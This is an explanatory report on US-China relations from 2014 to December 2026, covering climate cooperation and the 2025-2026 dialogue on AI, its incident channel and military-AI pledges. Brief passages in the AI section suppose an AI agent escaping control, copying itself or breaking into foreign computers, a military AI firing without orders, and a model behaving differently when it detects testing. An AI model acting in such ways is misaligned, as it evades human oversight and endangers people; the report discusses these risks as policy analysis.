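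Whether a truce that both sides use to prepare is dangerous depends on what each wants from the time. Suppose that losing Chinese rare earths would do 10 units of harm to the United States today, and losing American technology would do 10 units of harm to China. After three quiet years, new refineries have cut the American loss to 4, and Chinese chipmakers have cut China's loss to 6. Both countries have gained if each cares mainly about its own vulnerability. But if each cares mainly about its advantage over the other, China has lost ground, because it can now threaten a loss of only 4 while the United States can threaten one of 6. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might have preferred a confrontation at the start. Such a truce can therefore last while both sides think that time is helping them, and it may break down when one changes its mind.

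The best reply is that both governments would prepare anyway. The 2025 tariff war gave them strong reasons to reduce their dependence, and another one would probably make them hurry. A pause at least lets them do other things too. Hsiao wants them to restore a regular private channel like the one Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had with Wang Yi, and to reopen the consulates in Houston and Chengdu that they closed in 2020. She cautions that a détente that depends on two leaders could end whenever either loses interest.

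## How has the state of US-China relations affected climate cooperation?

Climate cooperation between the United States and China has broken down three times since 2014, twice because Donald Trump became president and once because of a dispute over Taiwan. The two countries' joint promises attract a lot of attention because together they emit about 40 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, but most of those promises restated plans each government already had.

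| Period | Relations | Climate cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2016 | Fair | Joint announcement of targets; both countries joined the Paris Agreement |
| 2017 | Fairly warm | Trump announced that the US would leave the agreement |
| 2018 to 2020 | Tariff war, then COVID-19 | Very little; China promised carbon neutrality on its own |
| 2021 to July 2022 | Bad | Talks resumed and produced two joint statements |
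| August to November 2022 | Very bad | China suspended the talks |
| 2023 to 2024 | A thaw, after a bad start | Sunnylands statement and a working group |
| January to October 2025 | Tariff war | The US began leaving the Paris Agreement again |
| November 2025 to December 2026 | Thaw | No revival; China agreed to buy American coal |

### The 2014 announcement and the Paris Agreement

On November 12, 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in Beijing. Relations were only fair at the time. That May, the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and China was building artificial islands in disputed waters.

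Obama promised to cut American greenhouse gas emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. The existing target was 17 percent by 2020, so the pace of cuts would roughly have to double after 2020. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, or earlier if possible. China had never before set a date for its emissions to stop growing. He also promised that non-fossil sources would supply about 20 percent of China's energy by 2030, up from about 11 percent.

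Both leaders were relying mostly on policies already under way. Obama's main tool was a power plant rule his administration had proposed in June 2014. The Supreme Court blocked it in 2016, and it never took effect. By 2025, American emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, largely because natural gas and renewables had replaced coal. China was already restricting coal around its biggest cities because of smog. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, judged that the United States had limited leverage over these domestic politics. The Lowy Institute's *China, climate politics and COP26* reports that many observers thought China could bring its 2030 date forward, and that it is known to "under-promise and over-deliver."

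The announcement did more for diplomacy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol had required cuts only from rich countries, and the main American objection was that it exempted China and India. Once China had a target, Obama could answer that objection, and other large developing countries found it harder to refuse targets of their own. The December 2015 Paris Agreement was the first to include every leading emitter, and it essentially ended the distinction between rich and developing countries for the major economies, as Jones recounts. But each country chose its own target, and the agreement had no credible system for verifying what governments did.

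In September 2016, Obama and Xi formally joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou. It could take effect only after countries producing at least 55 percent of global emissions had joined, and the United States and China produced about 38 percent. The agreement came into force on November 4, four days before Trump was elected.

### The first withdrawal

Trump announced on June 1, 2017, that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He had hosted Xi in Florida eight weeks earlier, and the tariff war was still a year away, so bad relations can't explain the decision. Rivalry was still part of his argument, since he complained that the agreement would hold back the American economy while letting China's emissions grow for years.

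Under the Paris Agreement's rules, Trump couldn't give formal notice of withdrawal until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect a year later, the day after the election that Joe Biden won, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Contact between the US and Chinese governments shrank in the meantime. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), says this happened because climate cooperation had depended on sponsorship by presidents and their envoys, so it contracted sharply when Trump withdrew his.

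In September 2020, without any American cooperation, China made its most ambitious climate promise up to that time. Xi promised that the country would reach carbon neutrality by 2060, which means removing as much carbon dioxide from the atmosphere each year as it emits. Relations with Washington were then at their worst in decades, and the Trump administration hadn't asked for any such promise. Xi may have wanted to look responsible beside Trump, and European governments had been pressing him to do more.

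### Kerry's talks

The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement on February 19, 2021, and Biden set a target of cutting emissions by 50 to 52 percent from 2005 levels by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. His envoy, John Kerry, tried to keep climate separate from other issues in US-China relations.

Beijing had already rejected the idea of separating climate cooperation from other disputes. In late January, after Secretary of State Antony Blinken said Washington would pursue climate talks while pressing China on other issues, Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian replied that climate cooperation was "closely linked with bilateral relations as a whole." When Kerry visited China again that summer, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him that climate cooperation "cannot possibly be divorced" from other tensions. According to the Wilson Center, Kerry answered that climate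 change was a global problem, not a bilateral one.

Kerry also faced criticism at home. In April 2021, he and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, agreed a joint statement in Shanghai that committed their countries to cooperating. The Wall Street Journal complained that Kerry had "kowtowed," Jones writes, and other conservatives accused him of ignoring atrocities in China and believing empty promises. Republican senators seized on Wang's remark that cooperation depended on an end to American interference. As Kerry held talks in September, Collins and Erickson (2021), in *China Is Laying Climate Traps for the United States*, warned American diplomats to be careful. Chinese officials could see that a future Republican president might undo whatever Kerry agreed to.

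Later that month, Xi told the United Nations that China would stop building coal power plants abroad. Kerry and many governments had asked for this. The pledge probably changed policy more than anything in the joint statements, since Chinese banks and builders were a major source of new coal plants in developing countries. But China completed some projects already under way and continued to build coal plants at home.

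In November 2021, Kerry and Xie surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow with another joint declaration. The United States repeated its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035, and China repeated a promise to reduce its coal use from 2026 to 2030. China also agreed to write a plan for controlling methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the two governments agreed to set up a working group. In *Can we compete with China and also save the planet?*, Zakaria (2021) called the declaration "a very small step" because it lacked the specific targets of 2014. He thought its main value was that serious dialogue had resumed.

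### The suspension of August 2022

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3, 2022. Two days after she left, China announced eight countermeasures. It canceled three military dialogues and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime, illegal immigration, legal assistance and climate change. This is the clearest case of bad relations stopping climate work. It is also an example of linkage, since China suspended the climate talks because the United States valued them and had no complaint about American climate policy itself.

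The formal suspension of climate talks lasted a little over three months. Biden and Xi agreed to resume them when they met in Bali on November 14, 2022. But a Chinese balloon over the United States caused another quarrel in February 2023, and Kerry didn't return to Beijing until that July.

The three months without talks had little discernible effect on emissions, because both governments were pursuing policies they wanted anyway. Eleven days after China announced the suspension, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with about $370 billion for clean energy and related programs. Its supporters in Congress argued partly that America had to compete with Chinese factories. China installed 87 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2022 and 217 gigawatts in 2023. A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor.

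### Sunnylands

Kerry and Xie negotiated their last major statement at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The two governments published it on November 14, 2023, the day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. Some of its commitments were more specific than those of 2021:

- Both countries supported a global goal of tripling renewable energy capacity by 2030, which they and the rest of the Group of 20 had already endorsed in September.
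- Both expected a "meaningful" absolute reduction in emissions from electricity during the 2020s, after those emissions had peaked. The statement gave no figure.
- Their next national targets, for 2035, would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.
- Each would pursue at least five large projects to capture carbon dioxide by 2030.
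- The working group promised at Glasgow would start work.

The statement didn't commit China to stop building coal plants. China had published its methane plan a week earlier, but the plan set no overall target for cutting methane. Most of the text restated existing policy, though the promise to cover all greenhouse gases went further than earlier Chinese targets.

China also kept this promise after the cooperation ended. Talks continued in 2024, but Beijing doubted that any agreement would survive another Trump victory, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. Trump won, and the working group stopped meeting. In September 2025, Xi announced a 2035 target that covered all greenhouse gases and would cut China's emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak. It was China's first promise of an absolute reduction, though many outside analysts had wanted about 30 percent. The Paris Agreement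 required every member to submit a new target, so Xi might have announced something similar without Sunnylands.

### The thaw without the climate

Trump began the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office. The US gave formal notice on January 27, 2025, and left a year later, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025). Iran, Libya and Yemen were the only other countries outside the agreement, the Council on Foreign Relations reports.

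In January 2026 he went further and announced that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which the Paris Agreement rests. No other country has announced that it would leave. The United Nations received formal notice on February 27, and the withdrawal takes effect on February 27, 2027 (United Nations, 2026). As of December 2026, the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a member of the convention.

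In practice, the United States had already stopped taking part. According to Carbon Brief, the country sent no delegation to the 2025 conference in Brazil, failed to report its emissions, stopped paying its share of the convention's budget and canceled $4 billion it had pledged to a climate fund for poorer countries. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries that supported a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and governments then postponed the plan.

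Experts disagree about how much the American absence from climate talks matters. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Carbon Brief that the talks would probably go better without Trump's negotiators. Sue Biniaz, who helped design the Paris Agreement, pointed out that the United States had often brokered compromises. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, wrote in *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* that the November 2026 conference in Türkiye ended with few meaningful commitments. That fits Biniaz's worry better, but similar conferences have also failed when Americans took part.

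US relations with China improved after the truce at Busan, and Xi made a three-day visit to Washington in September 2026. The summit's main results concerned trade, military communication and AI. Its most concrete result for the climate was China's agreement to import American coal, at least 10 million metric tons a year in 2027 and 2028, according to a White House statement reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Beijing has not confirmed that volume.

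The White House linked the purchase to Trump's effort to revive the American coal industry, according to *US China trade deal* (2026). *China's '10 million tonnes' US coal bet is about more than energy* (2026) explains that the purchase also benefits Beijing, which can buy more from American producers without opening more sensitive parts of its economy. China doesn't need the coal. It mined about 4.85 billion tons in 2025 and imported another 490 million, so 10 million tons is about sixteen hours' supply. The deal doesn't restore the coal trade to its level before the tariff war, because China bought more than 12 million tons of American coal in 2024, according to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026).

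Burning 10 million tons of coal releases roughly 25 million tons of carbon dioxide, about 0.2 percent of China's annual emissions. The net effect would be smaller if American coal replaced coal from China or Indonesia. The deal matters more as evidence that a thaw need not lead to climate cooperation when leaders want something else from it. Better relations made an energy agreement possible, but Trump wanted to use that agreement to sell coal.

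### Domestic politics as a separate condition

Since 2014, the US has had two presidents who wanted climate cooperation with China and one who didn't, and both kinds have governed through better and worse relations. Obama got the most cooperation, at a time when relations were fair. Biden also wanted it, but while relations were bad he got only modest statements and one suspension, followed by a somewhat better statement once relations improved. Trump didn't want it, and there was little or none in the fairly warm year of 2017, during the tariff wars or in the thaw of 2026.

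Climate cooperation therefore seems to require an American president who wants it, while the state of relations affects how much that president can achieve. The evidence covers only three presidents, and Xi has led China throughout, so we can't infer from it what a Chinese leader with no interest in the climate would do.

The record from 2014 to 2026 also complicates the idea that shared fear produces cooperation. The physical danger increased as the planet warmed, but in September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that climate change was the greatest "con job ever perpetrated on the world." A danger can bring rivals together only if the leaders on both sides believe in it, and in the United States that belief now divides along party lines. Money may contribute to the divide. Noema's *Trump's Climate Denial Is A Gift To China* cites a liberal advocacy group's estimate that the oil and gas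 industry spent nearly $450 million on behalf of Trump and other Republicans.

American law makes these reversals easy. Obama took the position that the Paris Agreement imposed no binding obligations, so he could join without the Senate's approval, which he would almost certainly not have obtained. This also allowed Trump to leave without a vote. Senate approval might not have prevented that, since Trump is also leaving the 1992 convention, which the Senate approved by 92 to 0. The Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether a president can withdraw from a treaty on his own, and the mainstream view among lawyers is that he can.

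A later president could bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement, though perhaps not easily. A country becomes a member 30 days after it submits the papers, but it must also belong to the UN climate convention. Some legal scholars think the Senate's 1992 vote still authorizes a president to rejoin the convention, which would take 90 days. Others think two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve again. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of 18 members of a House delegation to COP31 in Türkiye, predicted that the United States would need a Democratic administration in 2029 to lead on climate again, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). She acknowledged that other countries had lost trust in Washington. Because the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in both 2017 and 2025, Chinese negotiators have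 little reason to concede much in return for an American promise that may last only four years.

### Would pressure work faster?

Erickson and Collins argued for pressuring China because, in their view, the Communist Party's hold on power depends on economic growth, and growth depends on coal. They concluded that Xi would cut coal use only if coal began to threaten growth. They proposed that a coalition of industrial democracies tax goods according to the emissions from making them. Chinese steel made with coal would then cost more in those countries, and Chinese manufacturers would lose sales unless they used cleaner energy.

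They expected Beijing to extract concessions, and cited as an early example a February 2021 call with a Chinese leader in which Frans Timmermans, the European Commission's climate chief, reportedly avoided discussing human rights and the planned European carbon tax. The 2022 suspension is good evidence that they were right about linkage.

Geall, Peters and Tsang (2021), in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?*, replied that confrontation had failed before. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Western governments assumed they could push China into a last-minute deal, and the talks collapsed. They added that the Chinese government contains rival factions. In January 2021, for example, its environmental inspectors publicly criticized the national energy agency over coal. Foreign pressure might weaken the officials who want to cut emissions. It could also look unfair to poorer countries,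 because the United States and Europe have produced almost half of all carbon dioxide since 1850, and China only 12 percent. Jones doubted, on more practical grounds, that the United States would be reliable enough for the plan to work, since even Biden's chief economist thought carbon taxes were politically impossible there.

Jones was right about that. The coalition never formed, and the United States has no national carbon tax. In January 2026, however, the European Union began charging for the emissions from producing some imports, including steel, aluminum and cement. China had extended its carbon market to those three industries in 2025. The European charge was probably one reason, because importers can deduct any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid at home. This is some evidence that pressure can work, though the charge affects a small share of China's emissions.

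In their reply to Geall and colleagues, Erickson and Collins also made an estimate that we can now check: replacing 10 percent of China's coal power with renewables could require nearly as much wind capacity as China had ever built, or more than one and a half times as much solar. They wrote that "only true leverage" could make Beijing attempt this.

At the end of 2020, China had about 280 gigawatts of wind power and 250 of solar. By one estimate, replacing each tenth of the coal power it used in 2021 would take somewhat less than 280 gigawatts of new wind or about 380 of new solar. By the end of 2025, China had added about 360 gigawatts of wind and 950 of solar, enough to replace more than a third of that coal power. It built this capacity without a Western carbon coalition pressing it to do so.

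But China's coal power didn't fall by a third, because most of the new supply went to meet growing electricity use, which rose from about 7.5 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2020 to about 10.4 trillion in 2025. Coal plants generated slightly less power in 2025 than in 2024, but still more than in 2020. China's total carbon dioxide emissions have been roughly flat since early 2024. In 2024, Chinese companies started building about 95 gigawatts of new coal plants, the most in nearly a decade. Erickson and Collins were right that China would remain dependent on coal, but wrong that it would need outside pressure to build clean energy on this scale.

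The build-out owed more to industrial policy. Chinese leaders wanted to import less oil, clean up the air and dominate new industries. China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, and fierce competition between Chinese companies has cut prices to around 10 cents per watt, less than half the 2022 price. Cheap panels reduce emissions even in countries that never negotiated with Beijing. Pakistan, for example, imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024.

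Colgan and Miller thought this sort of rivalry could help the climate, and so far it seems to have done more than the joint statements. Yet better relations also helped create the solar industry. In the 2000s, Chinese factories sold most of their panels abroad, largely to Europeans who received generous subsidies, and they grew because those markets were open.

Western tariffs have since slowed the replacement of fossil fuels, though they may protect jobs and reduce dependence on a rival, which are reasonable aims. Since September 2024, the United States has charged an extra 100 percent on Chinese electric cars and 50 percent on solar cells, and the European Union has added duties of up to about 35 percent on the cars. Erickson and Collins wanted to penalize goods made with coal, but these tariffs apply regardless of how cleanly the goods are made. American buyers pay more than twice the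 Chinese price for solar panels.

A race to build clean energy also needs more than one serious competitor. In July 2025, Trump signed a law that ended the tax credit for electric cars that September and phased out most support for new wind and solar projects. American emissions rose that year. According to Associated Press' *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026), a UN report found in October 2026 that the world was heading for more warming than experts had projected a year earlier, and that the United States was a big reason.

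### A danger without a crisis

The Wilson Center recalls that at Geneva in 1985, Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded the Earth, and it suggests that climate change is now the equivalent. But climate change, unlike an invasion, doesn't arrive on a particular day.

By a rough calculation, any president has little to fear from delaying action on climate change. The United States emits about 5 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year. If abandoning climate policy made this 10 percent higher throughout a four-year term, the extra 2 billion tons would warm the planet by about a thousandth of a degree Celsius, since every trillion tons adds about 0.45 degrees. Nobody could feel that, and the warming would last for centuries after the president left office. By contrast, a mistake in the Cuban missile crisis could have killed millions of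 people within hours, including the leaders who made it.

Climate change also harms countries less equally than a nuclear war would. Jones compares the two dangers and concludes that rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe but have conflicting interests in almost everything short of it. He thinks adapting to a warmer climate could even increase rivalry. As seas warm, Chinese fishing fleets may go as far as Angola in search of new grounds, and Western, Chinese and Indian buyers may compete for African farmland.

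On the other hand, a country can safely cut emissions alone. If it builds cheap solar power, it gets electricity and cleaner air whatever its rival does, whereas scrapping its missiles while its rival keeps them may put it in danger. This is why China's emissions policy could continue through a suspension, two tariff wars and two American withdrawals. Climate action depends less on trust between great powers than arms control does, at least until the remaining cuts become expensive.

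Emissions cuts are harder to verify, however, than the destruction of a missile. Outside researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from energy fairly well if it publishes its energy statistics, but methane and emissions from farms and forests are much harder to estimate. This is an obstacle to the independently verified agreements Jones recommends.

Climate change builds slowly, so interruptions to US-China climate talks do less harm than losing a hotline during a nuclear crisis, which could be disastrous. The three months without climate talks in 2022 had no visible effect on the atmosphere. But a slow danger is also unlikely to cause a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, so an American president who doubts that climate change is dangerous can serve a full term without an event that forces him to reconsider.

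## What has the US-China thaw of 2025 and 2026 produced on AI?

Unlike climate change, an AI system could cause a crisis within hours, before either government knew whether the other had intended it. Since the truce at Busan, the United States and China have held an official dialogue on AI and agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of dangerous events. According to the United States, they have also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. They haven't agreed to any limits on what either country builds, and as of early December 2026 only the dialogue had clearly begun.

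### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Official talks on AI began in the previous thaw. On November 15, 2023, the day after the Sunnylands climate statement, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored the military contacts that China had cut off after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England with more than two dozen other governments.

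The AI talks that followed the Woodside summit consisted of one meeting, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The United States sent technology officials from the White House and the State Department. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, a diplomat responsible for the overall relationship, led China's delegation. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of the most capable systems and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on chips and wanted the United Nations to lead on AI rules. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Later that year they discussed a second round but never held it.

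US export controls on chips were probably the main obstacle. AI developers need very large numbers of advanced processors, and the United States had restricted their sale to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023, four weeks before the Woodside summit. Chinese officials therefore had reason to suspect that American talk of safety was another way to keep China behind. American officials treated the controls as a matter of national security and wouldn't bargain over them. By autumn 2024 a US presidential election was also approaching, and China had little reason to negotiate with an administration that might soon be gone.

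Biden and Xi also agreed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was their first joint pledge of this kind, but it required little of either country. The United States had adopted the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and Chinese leaders are unlikely to want a machine to make that decision for them.

The Lima statement also left out much of what worries specialists. It didn't cover the use of AI in early warning, where a system might mistake a flock of birds for incoming missiles and lead a general who has full control over a launch to order one. Neither government can inspect the software in the other's command system. Russia, which has far more nuclear weapons than China, was not a party to the statement. About two weeks after Lima, the Biden administration tightened the chip controls again.

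### From Busan to Washington

AI was a minor subject at Busan in October 2025. Xi mentioned it in a list of possible areas for cooperation, along with infectious disease and telephone fraud. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was much more powerful than any chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell there since the 2023 export controls.

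The leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026 and chartered two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They may have discussed AI at these two meetings, but their officials seem to have held no formal talks on it until September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman as saying on September 24 that the two sides had just held their "first dialogue" on AI, during the eighth round of their trade talks. A Chinese state television report on the financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) says Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks in New York. The spokesman meant the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva meeting had taken place two years earlier.

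One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that He Lifeng and Bessent already meet often and can speak for their leaders, which the officials at Geneva could do only to a limited extent. But neither runs a laboratory, an army or a cybersecurity agency. The arrangement also makes it easy to link AI safety to tariffs and rare earths, because the same people handle all three.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November. The two countries also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents."

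*China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports the same two results. It uses the term "AI" throughout, although the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence." Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

The wording could affect which incidents get reported. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, while Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. An American official who used the researchers' definition might conclude that a runaway coding agent was not an SI incident and didn't need to be reported. A Chinese official who read "AI-related incidents" literally could find thousands every year.

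Separately from the AI dialogue, the two sides agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry announcement reported by ABC News. They had not yet signed it, and the Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contact was an effort to make the calmer relationship last.

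The two militaries already have several such arrangements, including a telephone link between their defense ministries, set up in 2008, and two sets of rules from 2014, one on announcing exercises and one on encounters at sea and in the air. They haven't always used them. On February 4, 2023, after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Since a working telephone link already exists, the new memorandum would have to change how Chinese officials behave in a crisis.

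### What would the incident channel carry?

An alert system needs more rules than a hotline between two leaders, who can decide for themselves when to call. Officials have to know which events to report, how quickly and to whom. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that releases radiation that could affect safety in other countries.

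Neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything comparable for AI. Several quite different events might qualify:

- A developer loses control of an AI agent, which starts copying itself or breaking into computers abroad.
- Criminals or terrorists use a model to attack a power grid or design a pathogen.
- Someone steals a powerful model from the company that built it.
- A military AI system fires on the other side's ship or aircraft without orders.

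A naval command would be the first to know about a shooting at sea, but a private company would usually be the first to know that its agent had escaped. The incident channel connects governments, so a warning would usually have to wait until the company told its own government. A warning about a stolen model is also awkward because the American government might suspect China of the theft.

Neither government has publicly named an office to staff the AI channel. By contrast, American military personnel watch the Moscow hotline day and night and test it regularly. If the AI channel belongs to the dialogue that Bessent leads, the Treasury Department might be responsible for it, but the Treasury doesn't normally handle overnight emergencies. The two governments may intend to give the job to someone else.

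The harder problem is whether a government would use the line. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, which begins disrupting American hospitals. Warning Washington would do Beijing 3 units of harm, through embarrassment and what the warning revealed about the system. If Beijing kept quiet and Washington mistook the disruption for a deliberate attack, American retaliation would do China 10 units of harm. Beijing therefore gains from a warning only if it thinks the chance of that mistake is above 30 percent.

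A thaw changes both sides of this calculation. It might reduce the harm to Beijing from giving a warning to 1, because a friendlier government is less likely to exploit the admission. Beijing would then do better to warn if the chance of a mistake were above 10 percent. But a friendlier government is also less likely to assume the worst, which makes a mistake less likely. If the thaw reduced that chance from 40 percent to 5 percent, Beijing, which would have warned Washington before the thaw, would now keep quiet. The two countries would be less likely to fight, but the hospitals would get no warning. China's slow reporting of SARS, when its relations with Washington were fairly good, suggests that this could happen.

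By December 5, 2026, 71 days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, there was no public sign that the AI channel was working. The Soviet-American hotline began working the same number of days after the two governments signed the agreement in 1963. The comparison doesn't prove that the AI channel has failed, because the hotline needed cables and translators, while the hard part of the AI channel is deciding what to send through it. But we shouldn't yet count the channel as a safeguard.

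### Bessent's agenda

On November 10, Bessent set out US aims for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two countries to have no illusions about their differences. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems."

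Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control. He also said they had agreed to establish the channel for serious incidents. His offer to share methods was a modest advance on Geneva, where the Americans had mostly raised concerns.

Testing is a sensible place to start, because each country benefits if the other's companies catch a dangerous fault before release. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it. But some tests are sensitive. For example, to check whether a model can help make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it about the most important steps, so a full set of questions is partly a guide to making one. The two governments could safely share general methods, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects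 that it is being tested.

A serious exchange on AI testing would be difficult in practice on the American side because it would need both the Treasury and Commerce departments. Their secretaries, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, have disagreed about chip restrictions. Commerce writes those restrictions and also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models. Chinese testers might be unsure which department they were dealing with.

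### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The result that has attracted most attention comes from one American official, Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the major achievements of the trip.

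Bessent gave three descriptions of the agreement that differ in meaning. He first said that humans would take part in *any* military decision, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

These versions would affect existing weapons very differently. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because the crew may have only a few seconds to react. The first version would seem to prohibit automatic firing, and neither navy is likely to accept that. The last version would allow it, since one burst of gunfire is not a major operation. The last version would also allow a commander to order an attack and then leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets, because a human would be involved in the launch.

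The last version is the most believable and the least demanding, because both governments could probably accept Bessent's principle without changing any of their weapons. American policy already requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. China has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. The Communist Party is also very protective of its control over the army.

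Compliance with the Shenzhen understanding would be very difficult to verify. A satellite can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer read an AI system's recommendation before approving it. Like the 1973 Soviet-American promise to consult in a crisis, the understanding limits no weapons and gives inspectors nothing to check. It could still do some good. At least in the United States, where the president's promise is public, an officer who proposes to automate a dangerous decision now has to explain why the promise doesn't apply.

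### The Chinese account

Chinese reports of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control." Xinhua doesn't report that Trump agreed. In a longer version of the article, edited by Xiong (2026), Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence."

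"Under human control" could include military decisions, so the Chinese account doesn't contradict Bessent. Xi had also used almost the same phrase at the White House in September. Chinese officials may not have mentioned military decisions because the army hadn't approved any wording, or because they thought Bessent was exaggerating a vague exchange. But the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons. Both governments published that pledge in 2024, so each could hold the other to it. The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is a television interview, and Chinese officials could later deny that Xi agreed to more than a general principle.

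An even weaker claim about the meeting comes from a news aggregator. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and that Trump said they hadn't discussed a definition of superintelligence. No list of guardrails has appeared. The article also reports that the leaders agreed to maintain the tariff truce, while the Reuters story in AsiaOne says they left the truce for a later meeting.

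It isn't clear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times wrote that the White House was probably referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. If so, the second round of the AI dialogue may have been a few minutes of an hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Iran and Taiwan.

The AI channel can usefully be compared with the Board of Trade, which the leaders chartered in May and put into operation in September. The board's officials first met on November 13, by video. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week. Neither government appears to have announced a similar meeting of AI officials. But the board took six months to go from charter to first meeting, and at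 that pace the AI channel wouldn't start until spring 2027.

The table shows where each item stood in early December 2026.

| Item | What the two sides have agreed | What is working | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | One round in New York in September | Whether officials met again in November, who takes part and how often |
| Incident channel | To set one up | Nothing announced | What counts as an incident, how fast to report it and who answers |
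| Exchange of testing methods | The US expects it; China has not confirmed it | Nothing announced | Which tests, and which agencies would share them |
| Military crisis communications | To sign a memorandum | Older links, which China has sometimes refused to use | The terms, and whether they cover AI |
| Humans in military decisions | A principle, according to Bessent | Nobody outside can check | What "major" and "involved" mean |
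| Human control of nuclear use, from 2024 | A principle that both governments published | Nobody outside can check | The role of AI in early warning |

In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability." The plan might eventually settle some of the details in the last column, but Xinhua doesn't report whether it will cover AI.

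### Chips and rules

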